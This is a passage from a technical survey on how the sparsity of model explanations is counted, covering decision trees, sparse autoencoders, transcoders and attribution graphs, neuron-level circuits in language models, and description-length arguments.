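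Their algorithm scores each possible test by how mixed it leaves the resulting groups, as the standard algorithm CART does, but it multiplies the score by 0.97 if the test's variable is already on the path. Lower scores are better, so when scores are close, the algorithm favors variables already on the path. Over 20 datasets, the average number of variables per decision fell from CART's 3.97 to 2.93 with the same accuracy, about 82%. For credit-card defaults it fell from 4.29 to 1.45, also without losing accuracy. For poker hands it fell from 4.30 to 1.80, but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 52.9%.

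In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) train a neural network on tabular data, then train an SAE on its last hidden layer. The prediction is a weighted sum of the SAE's features. A separate program looks for a rule that describes the cases where each feature is strongly active, such as "aged 20 or under and working at most 24 hours a week".

On the German Credit data, 19 of the 57 features are active for the average decision. Rules have 2.9 conditions on average, so a full explanation of one decision would have about 55 conditions, though the application has only 20 variables. A plain logistic regression, which is a single weighted sum of the inputs, predicts equally well on these data. The network predicts types of forest cover much better than logistic regression does, but the average decision there uses 115 of 175 features. Elhadri and colleagues accept that so many active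 features make the model harder to interpret.

On German Credit, one neural network has an SEV of between one and two and another has a count of 19, mainly because the two measures count different things. XNNTab's count includes every feature that contributes to the prediction. The SEV includes only the variables that someone would have to swap, even though the model uses others too.

### The hidden selection rule

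The lookup table uses one entry per input, but counting only that entry leaves out the rule that selects it. The same objection applies to an explanation of a language model that names a few SAE features for one prompt. How serious the objection is depends on what selects the parts.

In a decision tree, the answers to the tests on a path determine which tests apply, so no separate rule is needed to select them. Someone who sees the ten tests on one path of the depth-10 tree can check each answer, and the other 1,013 tests cannot change the result. The path may even be longer than necessary. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) proves that a path can have arbitrarily many more variables than are needed to guarantee its prediction.

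In the contextual lasso, an unexplained neural network selects the explanatory variables. A reader who sees three terms for this hour can check the arithmetic but can't tell why the network selected those three or which it will select an hour later. The count of 2.8 also leaves out the contextual variables, which affect every prediction. Between 10 pm and 6 am, the median share of explanatory variables in use is zero. The typical night-time prediction is then just the constant β₀(z), so the network produces the whole prediction while the per-input count is zero. Thompson and colleagues say there are no definitive rules for dividing variables into explanatory and contextual groups. A designer can therefore lower the count by moving variables into the context, without making the model simpler.

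The problem is smaller if the context is simple. In an example on Beijing house prices, the context is only longitude and latitude, so Thompson and colleagues could draw a map of each coefficient. One map shows that having an elevator makes no difference to the price in the inner city. For the Belgian house, the month, day and hour give at most 12 × 7 × 24 = 2,016 contexts, so a table with one short model per context could replace the network. The table would make the selection rule visible, but at 2.8 terms per model it would have more than 5,600 terms. With 10 or 20 contextual variables, nobody could draw the map or read the table.

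XNNTab's rules only partly describe when its features are active. In a sample of features from the Adult data, the rules cover between 24% and 82% of the cases where the feature is strongly active. A feature can therefore influence a decision about someone who doesn't meet its rule, and that person can't tell this from the rule. Some features have no rule but still contribute to predictions.

The SEV can leave out even more. Sun, Wang and Rudin prove that a refusal by a decision tree has an SEV⁻ of 1 if switching a single test on its path leads directly to an approval leaf. In a balanced tree without pointless tests, the last test on every path separates an approval from a refusal, so every refusal has an SEV⁻ of 1, whether the tree has one test or 1,023. In the larger tree, each path has ten tests, and an applicant who learns which single change would have been enough doesn't learn about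 the other nine tests on which that depended.

The count can also include the selection rule, as *Optimal Decision Lists using SAT* (2020) does for lists of rules in which the first match decides. If the third rule applies, the explanation includes the conditions of the first two, because the reader needs to know why those rules didn't apply. By this count, the explanation for someone who matches none of the rules in Rudin's four-line model is the whole list.

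A short explanation can leave out how its parts were selected if those parts guarantee the decision whatever the rest of the model does. *Succinct Explanations With Cascading Decision Trees* (2020) describes a series of small trees that stops as soon as one of them gives a positive answer. The explanation is the path through that one tree, which made explanations of positive decisions more than 40% shorter than in an ordinary tree. The reader doesn't need the earlier trees, because a positive answer from any of them would have led to the same decision.

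### Rules that no past case contradicts

Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require a weaker form of this guarantee. Suppose a bank tells an applicant that it rejected them because their credit history was less than ten years long, but it has approved someone with a shorter history. *Computing Rule-Based Explanations by Leveraging Counterfactuals* (2022) points out that customers will see this as unfair, even if the two people differ in other ways that matter to the model.

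A rule is globally consistent if the model made the same prediction for everyone in the data who meets it. One example is "all 500 people with less than five years of credit history were predicted to default". Such a rule includes the conditions for applying it, so the reader doesn't need a separate selection rule. Two globally consistent rules with opposite predictions can't apply to the same person in the data. This prevents conflicts like the one between "young and male" and "few prior offences" in Rudin's arrest model, as long as the data include someone who fits both.

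The algorithm finds the shortest such rule for an applicant by searching for the smallest set of conditions that the applicant meets and that excludes everyone with the opposite prediction. This search is hard in general, but on data about 9,871 FICO applicants it took less than 30 seconds per rule.

The rules were short. In the 2019 version of the paper, which includes eight kinds of models, they averaged 2.14 conditions, and at least 95% had three or fewer. Their main drawback was limited coverage. A rule covered 1,020 people on average, but a tenth of the rules covered 29 or fewer and a twentieth covered 13 or fewer. A rule that covers so few people may be consistent by luck. Longer rules can cover more people, because each condition can be looser when others help to exclude the exceptions. In a version of the data with only yes-or-no variables, one extra condition raised average coverage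 by roughly 300 people, from 778.

Allowing exceptions can also increase coverage. *Explaining with Greater Support* (Peng, Dai and colleagues, 2023) relaxes the consistency requirement so that each rule can apply to more people. *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues, 2022) also allows exceptions, but to shorten explanations, because those that guarantee a tree's prediction can be too long for people to understand. With either method, some applicants will again meet the stated conditions and get the opposite decision.

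Even a rule with no exceptions among past cases may fail for the next applicant. Like ProPublica's model of COMPAS, it can also use factors that the model being explained ignores. Rudin and Shaposhnik call their rules "summary-explanations" for this reason, and would prefer to apply them to models that people can already understand.

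## Which count claims about language models rely on

Most models in the previous section had no more than a few dozen variables, but explanations of language models draw on many more. Because a language model processes every token of a prompt in dozens of layers, a "per input" count may cover one token in one layer, one token in all the layers, or the whole prompt. If each of 32 layers has 50 active features per token, that makes 1,600 for one token in all the layers and 16,000 for a prompt of ten tokens.

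### Sparse autoencoders on large models

In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million features on the activations of a single layer of GPT-4, OpenAI's large model, five-sixths of the way through the network. They used Makhzani and Frey's method of keeping only the k largest activations, which let them set the per-input count directly.

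Only 7% of the features were dead, which leaves about 15 million in use. Gao and colleagues note that Anthropic's SAE with 34 million features had only 12 million live ones. A feature counts as dead here if it doesn't fire in 10 million tokens. But a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens on average has a 37% chance of not firing in a sample of that size, so some "dead" features may just be very rare, which makes the total count hard to determine.

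The size of the error depends heavily on the measure. GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model with 10% of its training compute when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations. Earlier studies compared the damage from an SAE with the damage from setting all the activations to zero, and the same SAE scores 98.2% by that measure. Gao and colleagues distrust the older measure because zeroing the activations harms the model so badly that even a poor SAE gets a high score.

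They also fitted a formula for the reconstruction error of GPT-4 SAEs with n features, k of which are active per token. Always guessing the average activations would give an error of 1.

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

For two dictionary sizes and two values of k, the formula gives these errors:

| Features in the dictionary | 32 active | 128 active |
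|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 16.8 million | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Compared with the small dictionary with 32 active features, quadrupling the number of active features reduces the error to 0.34, while making the dictionary 128 times larger instead reduces it to 0.30. Researchers who want to keep the per-input count low therefore have a good reason to build very large dictionaries. With 32 active features, the larger models in the GPT-4 family also needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error.

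The second half of the formula doesn't include n, so it implies that no dictionary could get the error below about 0.18 with 128 active features. But the formula must eventually fail as the dictionary grows. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature, by having a separate feature for every possible set of activations. Such a dictionary would explain no more than a lookup table. A low error at a low per-input count is therefore informative only if the dictionary is small compared with the variety of inputs.

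Gao and colleagues found in tests on the small model GPT-2 that larger dictionaries improved almost every measure of quality they tried. Increasing the number of active features per input had mixed effects. It became harder to use token patterns to describe when a feature fires, but up to a point, the SAE was more likely to have a feature that matched a known concept, such as the sentiment of a text.

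More recent SAEs often have smaller dictionaries but cover every layer. One example is Qwen-Scope, a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen models. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for inspecting features, lists it as a May 2026 release. According to *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*, a summary of the project, it has a separate SAE for each layer of seven models, and each SAE keeps 50 or 100 features per token. The dictionary for one layer of the nine-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model has about 64,000 features. For a model with 32 such layers, the SAEs would have about two million features in total, with 1,600 or 3,200 active on each token.

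Neuronpedia also has SAEs for Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Llama 3.3 70B. Shone and Dunlap confirm that few current tools use neurons. Most use learned features, other directions in the activations, or separate models that describe activations in words. Many practical uses of SAEs, such as detecting toxic text, need only a few relevant features, so the length of the dictionary hardly matters.

### A replacement for the network's neurons

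An SAE describes the activations at one layer, but not how they lead to the activations at the next. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used transcoders to trace this. A transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input, using a few active features from a large dictionary, so it can replace the layer's neurons.

Their version is a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the output of that MLP layer and all later ones. The predicted output of layer ℓ is

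ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of feature activations in layer 1, and the matrix D(1→ℓ) holds what each of those features adds to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error over all layers plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty for each feature rises with its activation and then levels off, so the total penalty is closer to a count of active features than an ordinary SAE's penalty is.

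With an ordinary transcoder for each layer, a concept such as Copenhagen may need a new feature at every layer that passes it on. A cross-layer transcoder can use the same feature throughout. On one prompt, this cut the average path from prompt to answer from 3.7 steps to 2.3. The shorter path isn't necessarily more accurate. The ordinary transcoders showed Copenhagen and Denmark features strengthening each other over several layers, and if the model works that way, the cross-layer version doesn't show this.

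Ameisen and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on two models. The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token across all layers, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 21.7%. The average Haiku feature therefore fires on about one token in 128,000 (30 million divided by 235).

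The researchers wanted the number of active features per input to be in the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave readable graphs. For Haiku, they strengthened the sparsity penalty as the dictionary grew, since the number of active features would otherwise have grown too. They put no such limit on the size of the dictionary, which they increased from 300,000 features to 30 million.

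A larger dictionary takes more computing time, while a larger per-input count makes each explanation take longer to read. By one estimate, a dictionary of two million features for a model with two billion parameters would take about 210 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and one of five million features for a model with nine billion parameters about 3,844 hours.

Replacing all the MLP layers with the transcoder gives a "replacement model". For the 18-layer model, the replacement agreed with the original about the most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, but a replacement that gives a different answer half the time is still a poor guide to the original.

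They therefore build a corrected version for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add back the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's prediction. They also hold constant the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves from each token to each other token, and the factors that rescale the activations. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but this match is guaranteed, so it is not evidence that the features explain the output. The corrections have no interpretation and differ for every prompt.

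### From thousands of active features to a drawing

In an attribution graph, the nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the correction terms and the likely output tokens. A feature active on two tokens appears twice. The strength of a connection between two features is the first feature's activation multiplied by a weight that measures how strongly the first affects the second. With attention fixed, the strengths of all the connections into a feature add up to its value before the activation threshold.

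"Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has about ten tokens. With 235 active features per token, its graph would have about 2,350 feature nodes, and even short prompts can produce millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues therefore prune the graph:

1. They ignore the signs of the connections and rescale them so that those going into each node add up to one. The matrix A holds the results.
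2. They add up the influence along paths of every length, which is A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
3. They rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the highest until these account for 80% of it. They then prune the remaining connections in a similar way, with a threshold of 98%.

Suppose 60% of the influence on the output comes directly from feature X, and half of the influence on X comes from feature Z. Z then has an influence of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 on the output through X, even if Z has no direct connection to it. A method that measured only direct connections would miss this influence.

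Pruning typically leaves about one in ten nodes and one in 500 connections. The number of nodes left depends on the threshold, and Ameisen and colleagues call their choice of threshold arbitrary. The table shows the results for one prompt that asked for an acronym. The completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features still in the graph, rather than from corrections or pruned nodes.

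| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Many pruned graphs still have hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simpler diagram of the groups. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses such diagrams to study Haiku. When Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, Haiku answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that Haiku's answer depends on the intermediate step through Texas.

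A low count doesn't show that a simplified diagram is complete. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't measure how much of the output these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit necessary but uninteresting features, such as one for the fact that a prompt is about mathematics. The published drawings therefore have the lowest counts but no error figure. The researchers tested the larger graphs on 20 prompts by ablating features. The graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another correlated at 0.72 with the effects of ablation. In separate tests that disturbed the activations, the corrected model's response was fairly similar to the original's one layer later, but the differences grew over further layers.

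Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are all successes, which they call a biased sample, and even these show only a small part of what the model does. After studying many graphs, they concluded that only "an overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from five organisations including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the work on attribution graphs.

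The node count also leaves out things that affect the answer. Since the method fixes the attention patterns, a graph can't explain why the model took information from one token and not another. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" came earlier, but not that it attended to that word because "Aunt" came before it. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right answer. The contextual lasso likewise doesn't show why it selected the parts it did.

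Inactive features can matter too. Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question, which are active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. If Haiku makes up an answer about a familiar name, part of the explanation is that these default features are off. A graph of active features doesn't show this unless the researchers already suspect it and add the inactive features themselves.

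### A circuit of 200 neurons

Arora and colleagues looked for small circuits without training a dictionary. Their main test was whether Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, makes a verb agree with its subject. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents", which should continue with "are", and "The parent", which should continue with "is". Some of the four sentence types put another noun between the subject and the verb.

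For each type, they used 300 pairs to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the gap between the model's scores for the two verb forms. They kept the neurons with the largest contributions, set all the others to their average values and tested the result on 40 new pairs. Their measure of success is

faithfulness = (gap with the circuit − gap with no neurons) / (gap with the full model − gap with no neurons)

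where "no neurons" means that every neuron has its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit restores the whole gap. About 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb form, and about 200 gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Ablating those 200 and leaving the rest intact removed almost the whole effect.

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues attribute this partly to the fact that many studies counted the outputs of an MLP layer, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons. Counting the neurons' own activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better way of estimating each neuron's contribution closed the remaining gap with SAEs. It needs one backward pass through the network, compared with ten for the older method in their setup.

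Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders clearly beat neurons, but they selected neurons by activation, setting every neuron below a fixed threshold to zero. Arora and colleagues instead chose neurons by their estimated effect on a particular answer. A neuron can be strongly active without affecting that answer, so selecting by effect should find smaller circuits. Arora and colleagues also repeated the Dallas analysis with neurons in a version of Llama and found small groups that link a city to its state. Changing these neurons' activations changed the answer, much as changing features did in Haiku.

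Unlike an attribution graph, the verb circuit uses the same neurons for every sentence of a given type, so its total count is as low as its per-input count, about 200. A reader could in principle study every neuron in it. But this is global sparsity over a very narrow set of inputs. The neurons outside the circuit keep their average values, which can still carry information the test sentences share, such as the fact that a verb comes next. The faithfulness score also doesn't measure which verb the model chooses. The 200 neurons determine the choice between "is" and "are", but producing either word may take many others. A thousand such behaviours could need anywhere from 200 to 200,000 neurons, depending on how much their circuits overlap.

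### Switching off the weakest neurons

Tigges and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire asked how many neurons a model needs for its predictions in general. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In such a model, each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. This model also has a shared expert that is on for every token.

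The chosen experts have 4,096 neurons per layer. On each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest activations in each layer (7.8%), which produced the 2.9% rise in loss. In their abstract, they call the effect on the model's capabilities modest. Whether it is modest depends on how hard it would be to regain the lost performance. If doubling a model's training compute reduces its loss by 3%, a 2.9% rise is roughly equivalent to halving the compute.

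The 7.8% doesn't include the shared expert, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. inneratom-ai calculated that with the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons. This would fit a shared expert of 512 neurons, since (320 + 512) / (4,096 + 512) is 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, so that weak neurons in the shared expert can also be removed, the model needs 12% to stay within the same rise in loss.

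The 320 neurons differ from token to token, so the result concerns the per-input count. It doesn't mean that 92.2% of the neurons could be removed permanently, because a neuron that is weak on one token may be essential on another. Tigges and colleagues argue separately that most neurons have one main role, a claim that matters for the total count.

### Why the share falls while the number rises

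The ablation result came from one model. Of the 23 models that inneratom-ai tested with the same limit on the rise in loss, 17 were dense, which means that they have no router and every neuron is available for every token. The pattern in Gemma 3, where larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number, also holds in the other three dense families:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
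|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share is the number needed divided by the number available, so it falls whenever the number available grows faster than the number needed. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the number available grew by a factor of 36, from about 37,000 to 1.33 million, while the number needed grew by a factor of about 20.

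Larger networks are more selective in the sense that they use a smaller share of their neurons on each input. The number of neurons used still rises, and this is the relevant count for someone reading the explanation of a prediction, because a reader's capacity doesn't grow with the network. The rising number is a reason not to treat the falling share as evidence that larger models are easier to understand, although each neuron might have a clearer role in a larger model.

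The increase in the number of neurons may be partly due to the test. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller absolute amount. For example, a loss of 3 can rise by 0.087, but a loss of 2 can rise by only 0.058. The larger model needs more neurons to meet this stricter limit. Allowing the same absolute rise in loss for every model would probably make the increase in neurons smaller, but it seems unlikely to remove a twentyfold increase.

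These numbers are consistent with the finding that 200 neurons are enough for subject-verb agreement. Both are per-input counts of neurons, but they differ by a factor of more than 1,000 because the agreement test preserves only the contrast between two verb forms, while the other test preserves nearly everything the model predicts about any text.

### The effect of the router

A router complicates these measurements because it selects experts before anyone counts neurons. If a layer has 128 experts of equal size and the router picks eight, keeping 7.8% of the neurons in those eight means keeping about 0.5% of the layer's neurons. Either figure could appear in an abstract as "the share of neurons needed", and neither would account for the router's role in choosing the experts.

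The router can also make individual neurons look more selective than they are. Suppose a neuron would respond to both "Tuesday" and "bank", but the router sends only days of the week to its expert. A researcher who looks at the tokens that reach the neuron will see it respond only to days of the week.

In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai compared the router with k-means, a standard algorithm for grouping similar items. When the researchers looked only at tokens that the router had sent to an expert, the strongest activations of that expert's neurons fell on few distinct tokens. The neurons were almost as selective on groups that k-means had made from the same tokens. Much of their apparent selectivity therefore comes from sorting the tokens first, which k-means can do without any information about the experts.

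*The Expert Strikes Back* also reports that neurons in experts mix fewer concepts than neurons in dense models, and that the gap widens as the router picks fewer experts. It explains this differently, concluding that sparse routing pushes the neurons themselves towards single concepts. The k-means result makes that conclusion less secure. But a neuron in an expert receives only the tokens that the router sends, so its selectivity is real when the model is running. An explanation that uses this selectivity should count the router as part of the selection rule. None of this necessarily applies to Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is, and inneratom-ai hasn't yet run the comparison there.

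### The counts side by side

The table below collects the main figures. The errors are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The GPT-4 figures come from the fitted formula with 128 active features.

| Explanation | Source | Per-input count | Total count | Error left over | Count behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on one layer of GPT-4 | Gao and colleagues | 128 per token | 16.8 million | 23% of reconstruction | Per-input |
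| Transcoder, 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues | 88 per token | 10 million | 11.5% of reconstruction | Per-input |
| Transcoder, Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 235 per token | 30 million | 21.7% of reconstruction | Per-input |
| Pruned graph for one acronym | Ameisen and colleagues | 55 nodes per prompt | 10 million | Completeness of 0.70 | Per-input |
| Verb circuit, Llama 3.1 8B | Arora and colleagues | About 200 neurons | About 200 for one sentence type | Almost none for the verb form | Total, on a narrow task |
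| Strongest neurons, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Tigges and colleagues | 320 per layer, plus the shared expert | Neurons in all experts | 2.9% rise in loss | Per-input, as a share |
| Strongest neurons, smallest Gemma 3 | inneratom-ai | 14,000 per token | About 37,000 | 2.9% rise in loss | Per-input, as a number |
| Strongest neurons, largest Gemma 3 | inneratom-ai | 286,000 per token | About 1.33 million | 2.9% rise in loss | Per-input, as a number |

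## The view that the whole description should be short

An explanation has a number of features active on each input and a number of features in its dictionary, and researchers can often lower one by raising the other, as the SAEs for GPT-4 showed. To decide which explanation is simpler overall, they need to measure both on one scale. One method from information theory is to write the whole explanation as a message and count the bits, including those needed to name the active features and to describe every feature in the dictionary. The minimum description length (MDL) principle, which statisticians use to choose between models, favours the shortest message that is accurate enough.

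### A message in two parts

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, worked out this view for SAEs. They imagine a sender who wants to tell a receiver a network's activations on many tokens, within some tolerated error. The sender transmits the decoder once and then, for each token, a code that lists the active features and their strengths. The receiver uses the decoder to rebuild the activations from the codes.

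A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a requirement called independent additivity, under which the description of several features together must be the sum of their separate descriptions. A dictionary of 25,000 features has about 312 million pairs, too many to learn one by one, so a reader has to be able to understand each feature by itself. An ordinary SAE meets the requirement because its decoder only adds directions. A more powerful decoder might need fewer bits, but the effect of one feature would then depend on which others were active.

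The message doesn't include the encoder, because the sender runs it and the receiver gets only the results. This description length therefore leaves out the selection rule.

### The bits for one token

Suppose that L0 features are active out of a dictionary of D, and that each activation takes B bits. The code for one token then needs at most

L0 × (B + log₂ D)

bits, where log₂ D is the number of yes-or-no answers it takes to single out one feature among D. Ayonrinde and colleagues applied this to an SAE for one layer of GPT-2 with 65 active features out of 25,000, at 7 bits per activation. Since log₂ 25,000 is about 14.6, the code takes about 1,405 bits per token. The layer's activations are lists of 768 numbers, so sending them directly at 7 bits each would take 5,376. The comparison flatters the SAE, as its inventors admit, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations.

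They also considered the opposite extreme, a dictionary with one feature for every possible input. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and the SAE's training texts were 128 tokens long, so there are 50,257¹²⁸ possible inputs, and naming one takes 1,999 bits. Adding 7 bits for the activation, as the formula requires, gives 2,006. The published figure is 13,993 because they multiplied by 7 instead of adding it. When a reader couldn't reproduce the number, one of the authors confirmed the multiplication and replied that 1,999 bits would still be more than the SAE's 1,405. That is true, but with the corrected figure the SAE's code is only 30% shorter than the code for the extreme case, compared with 90% using the published figure.

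Even the lower figure allows for texts that nobody will ever write. A dataset of a billion tokens produces at most a billion different lists of activations. A lookup table with one entry for each list would need 30 bits to identify an entry and 7 for its strength, or 37 bits per token. By the per-token formula, the lookup table's descriptions are 38 times shorter than the SAE's.

The formula also penalizes big dictionaries only lightly in less extreme cases. Doubling the dictionary adds one bit for each active feature, which for the GPT-2 SAE is 65 bits, or less than 5%. The bigger dictionary offsets this increase if it does the same job with 62 active features. A dictionary a thousand times as large offsets its increase if it needs only 44.

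In a realistic example from the fitted formula for GPT-4, a dictionary of 16.8 million features with 32 active has a slightly lower error than one of 131,072 features with 128 active. Each active feature takes 7 bits for its activation, plus 17 bits to identify it in the small dictionary or 24 in the large one. The code therefore takes 128 × (7 + 17) = 3,072 bits with the small dictionary and 32 × (7 + 24) = 992 bits with the large one. A researcher who counted only these bits would choose the large dictionary, which has 128 times as many features, and so would one who counted only the active features per input.

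### The cost of the dictionary

The GPT-2 dictionary contains 25,000 × 768 numbers. At 8 bits each (one more than for activations, because these numbers can be negative), it takes 153.6 million bits, as many as the codes for about 109,000 tokens. The SAE saves 3,971 bits per token compared with sending raw activations, so the savings exceed the size of the dictionary after about 38,700 tokens. Over a billion tokens, the dictionary adds only 0.15 bits per token. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore leave it out when there is a lot of data.

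That is reasonable for an ordinary SAE, whose dictionary stays the same size however much text it describes. A lookup table's dictionary grows with the data, because each new token brings another entry of 768 × 8 = 6,144 bits. For a billion tokens, the costs per token are:

| Explanation | Code | Share of the dictionary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 5,376 | 0 | 5,376 |
| SAE with 65 of 25,000 features active | 1,405 | 0.15 | 1,405 |
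| Lookup table with one entry per token | 37 | 6,144 | 6,181 |

This view rules out the lookup table only because it counts the length of the dictionary as part of the description. Anyone who leaves that length out has to limit the size of the dictionary in some other way.

Reading the whole dictionary takes a person the same time whether they go on to study ten of the network's decisions or ten million. At one minute per feature, 25,000 features take about 417 hours, and 16.8 million take 280,000 hours, or 140 working years. Someone who wants to understand a single decision can look up only the features active in it, so the per-token code is roughly the right thing to count for that purpose, but they would have to read the whole dictionary to learn everything the network might represent.

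### When splitting a feature saves bits

Description length is a test of whether feature splitting is worthwhile. Suppose that two concepts, A and B, are each present on 10% of inputs and are either on or off. An SAE can have one feature for each concept, or three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. At most one of the three is active on any input, so splitting always lowers the average number of active features per input, but it raises the total number of features from two to three.

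To send whether a feature with firing frequency p is on takes an average of

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. A rare feature costs little, because the receiver already expects it to be off. Adding up H(p) over the features gives the length of the code.

| How often A and B occur together | Features | Average active | Bits per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs (independent) | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
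| 1% of inputs (independent) | 3 | 0.19 | 0.954 |
| 9% of inputs | 2 | 0.20 | 0.938 |
| 9% of inputs | 3 | 0.11 | 0.598 |

A sparsity penalty favours splitting in both cases. Description length favours it only when the concepts occur together on more than about 2.5% of inputs, or a quarter of the inputs that contain each one. Ayonrinde and colleagues think this matches the intuition that a combination deserves its own entry if it comes up often enough. The extra entry would add 6,144 bits to the GPT-2 dictionary, and a saving of 0.34 bits per input would offset that after about 18,000 inputs.

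The test doesn't always discourage splitting. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could learn six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could learn all nine combinations, only one of which is active. If every input has one colour and one shape, and all nine combinations are equally likely, the code takes 5.51 bits with six features and 4.53 with nine. Description length therefore favours the nine combinations, even though colour and shape are independent. The six-feature code wastes bits because it sends "not red" and "not green" separately after sending "blue". Sending one of three colours and one of three shapes would take only 3.17 bits, but a standard SAE has no groups of mutually exclusive features.

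### Strokes, digits and blocks of directions

Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their criterion on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They trained SAEs of different sizes to the same reconstruction error and compared the lengths of the codes. Narrow SAEs with many active features learned small fragments of digits. Very wide SAEs with few active features learned nearly whole digits, and the researchers had to stop training early to keep them from memorising the training images. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest code, and its features were longer line segments that several digits could share.

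The segments do seem like the most sensible parts. But people can judge the parts of a digit by eye, which nobody can do for a layer of a language model, so the experiment shows only that the criterion works in a case where people need it least. MNIST also has only 60,000 training images. At the 5 bits per number that the researchers used for activations, a dictionary of 1,000 features with 784 pixels each would add about 65 bits per image, so it isn't obvious that they could ignore the dictionary here.

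Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, do charge for the dictionary. They train on the activations of DINOv3, a vision model, and group directions into blocks that switch on and off together. Their message has four parts:

bits per token = which blocks are active + their activations + the remaining error + dictionary ÷ number of tokens

The description length includes the bits needed to correct the remaining error, so dictionaries with different errors can be compared. Most of the saving from using blocks comes from identifying the active parts. Choosing 16 blocks of three directions from 8,192 blocks takes about 164 bits, while choosing 48 single directions from the same 24,576 directions takes about 497. Blocks require more bits in other ways, since every direction in a chosen block needs its own number.

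Overall, blocks gave shorter messages than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity that Fel and colleagues tried, and the best blocks had two to four dimensions. In an older vision model, InceptionV1, many neurons and SAE features each respond to curves within a narrow range of orientations. A single block covered all the orientations, so a continuous quantity that had been split into many components became one component again. However, a reader has to understand several dimensions to interpret a block, and only one to interpret a single feature.

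Including the dictionary in the formula has little effect when there is a lot of data. With 8,192 blocks of three dimensions and a billion tokens, the dictionary adds about 0.3 bits per token. Researchers who want a small total need to penalise it directly. *A Unified Probabilistic Framework for Dictionary Learning with Parsimonious Activation* (2025) uses a penalty that favours using fewer dictionary entries. On a standard set of small photographs, this penalty gave better reconstructions than the usual sparsity penalty, with fewer entries in use.

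### Features with holes

An SAE can also lower its per-input count without adding any features. Because "short" starts with S, a feature for "short" can include that information, and the general feature for words that start with S can then stay off. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. The general feature seems to have a clear meaning but doesn't fire on some of the inputs that fit it.

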